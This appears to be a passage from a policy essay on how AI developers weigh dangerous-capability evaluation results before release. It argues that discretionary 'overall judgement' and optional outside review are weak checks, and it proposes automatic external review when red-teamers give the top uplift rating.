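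Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for an overall judgement of the evidence. This is sensible because no single score covers knowledge, planning and practical help, and evaluators should give less weight to a test that went wrong. However, people who want to release a model can sincerely find a reason to discount each worrying result. Anthropic's reasons for discounting Mythos 5's best results were plausible, but the company had a commercial interest in accepting them.

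Supporters of overall judgement reply that outsiders can review it, but outsiders have so far had limited means to do so. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at other developers. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents outside assessment as a way to confirm developers' claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when they need it.

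A review would be a stronger check if it were automatic. A developer could promise that whenever a red-teamer gives the top uplift rating, an outside group will see the full evidence and publish its opinion before release. People who had examined the model would make the judgement, but the company could not decide to skip the review after seeing the ratings. It could still avoid a review by hiring lenient red-teamers, so someone else would have to choose them.
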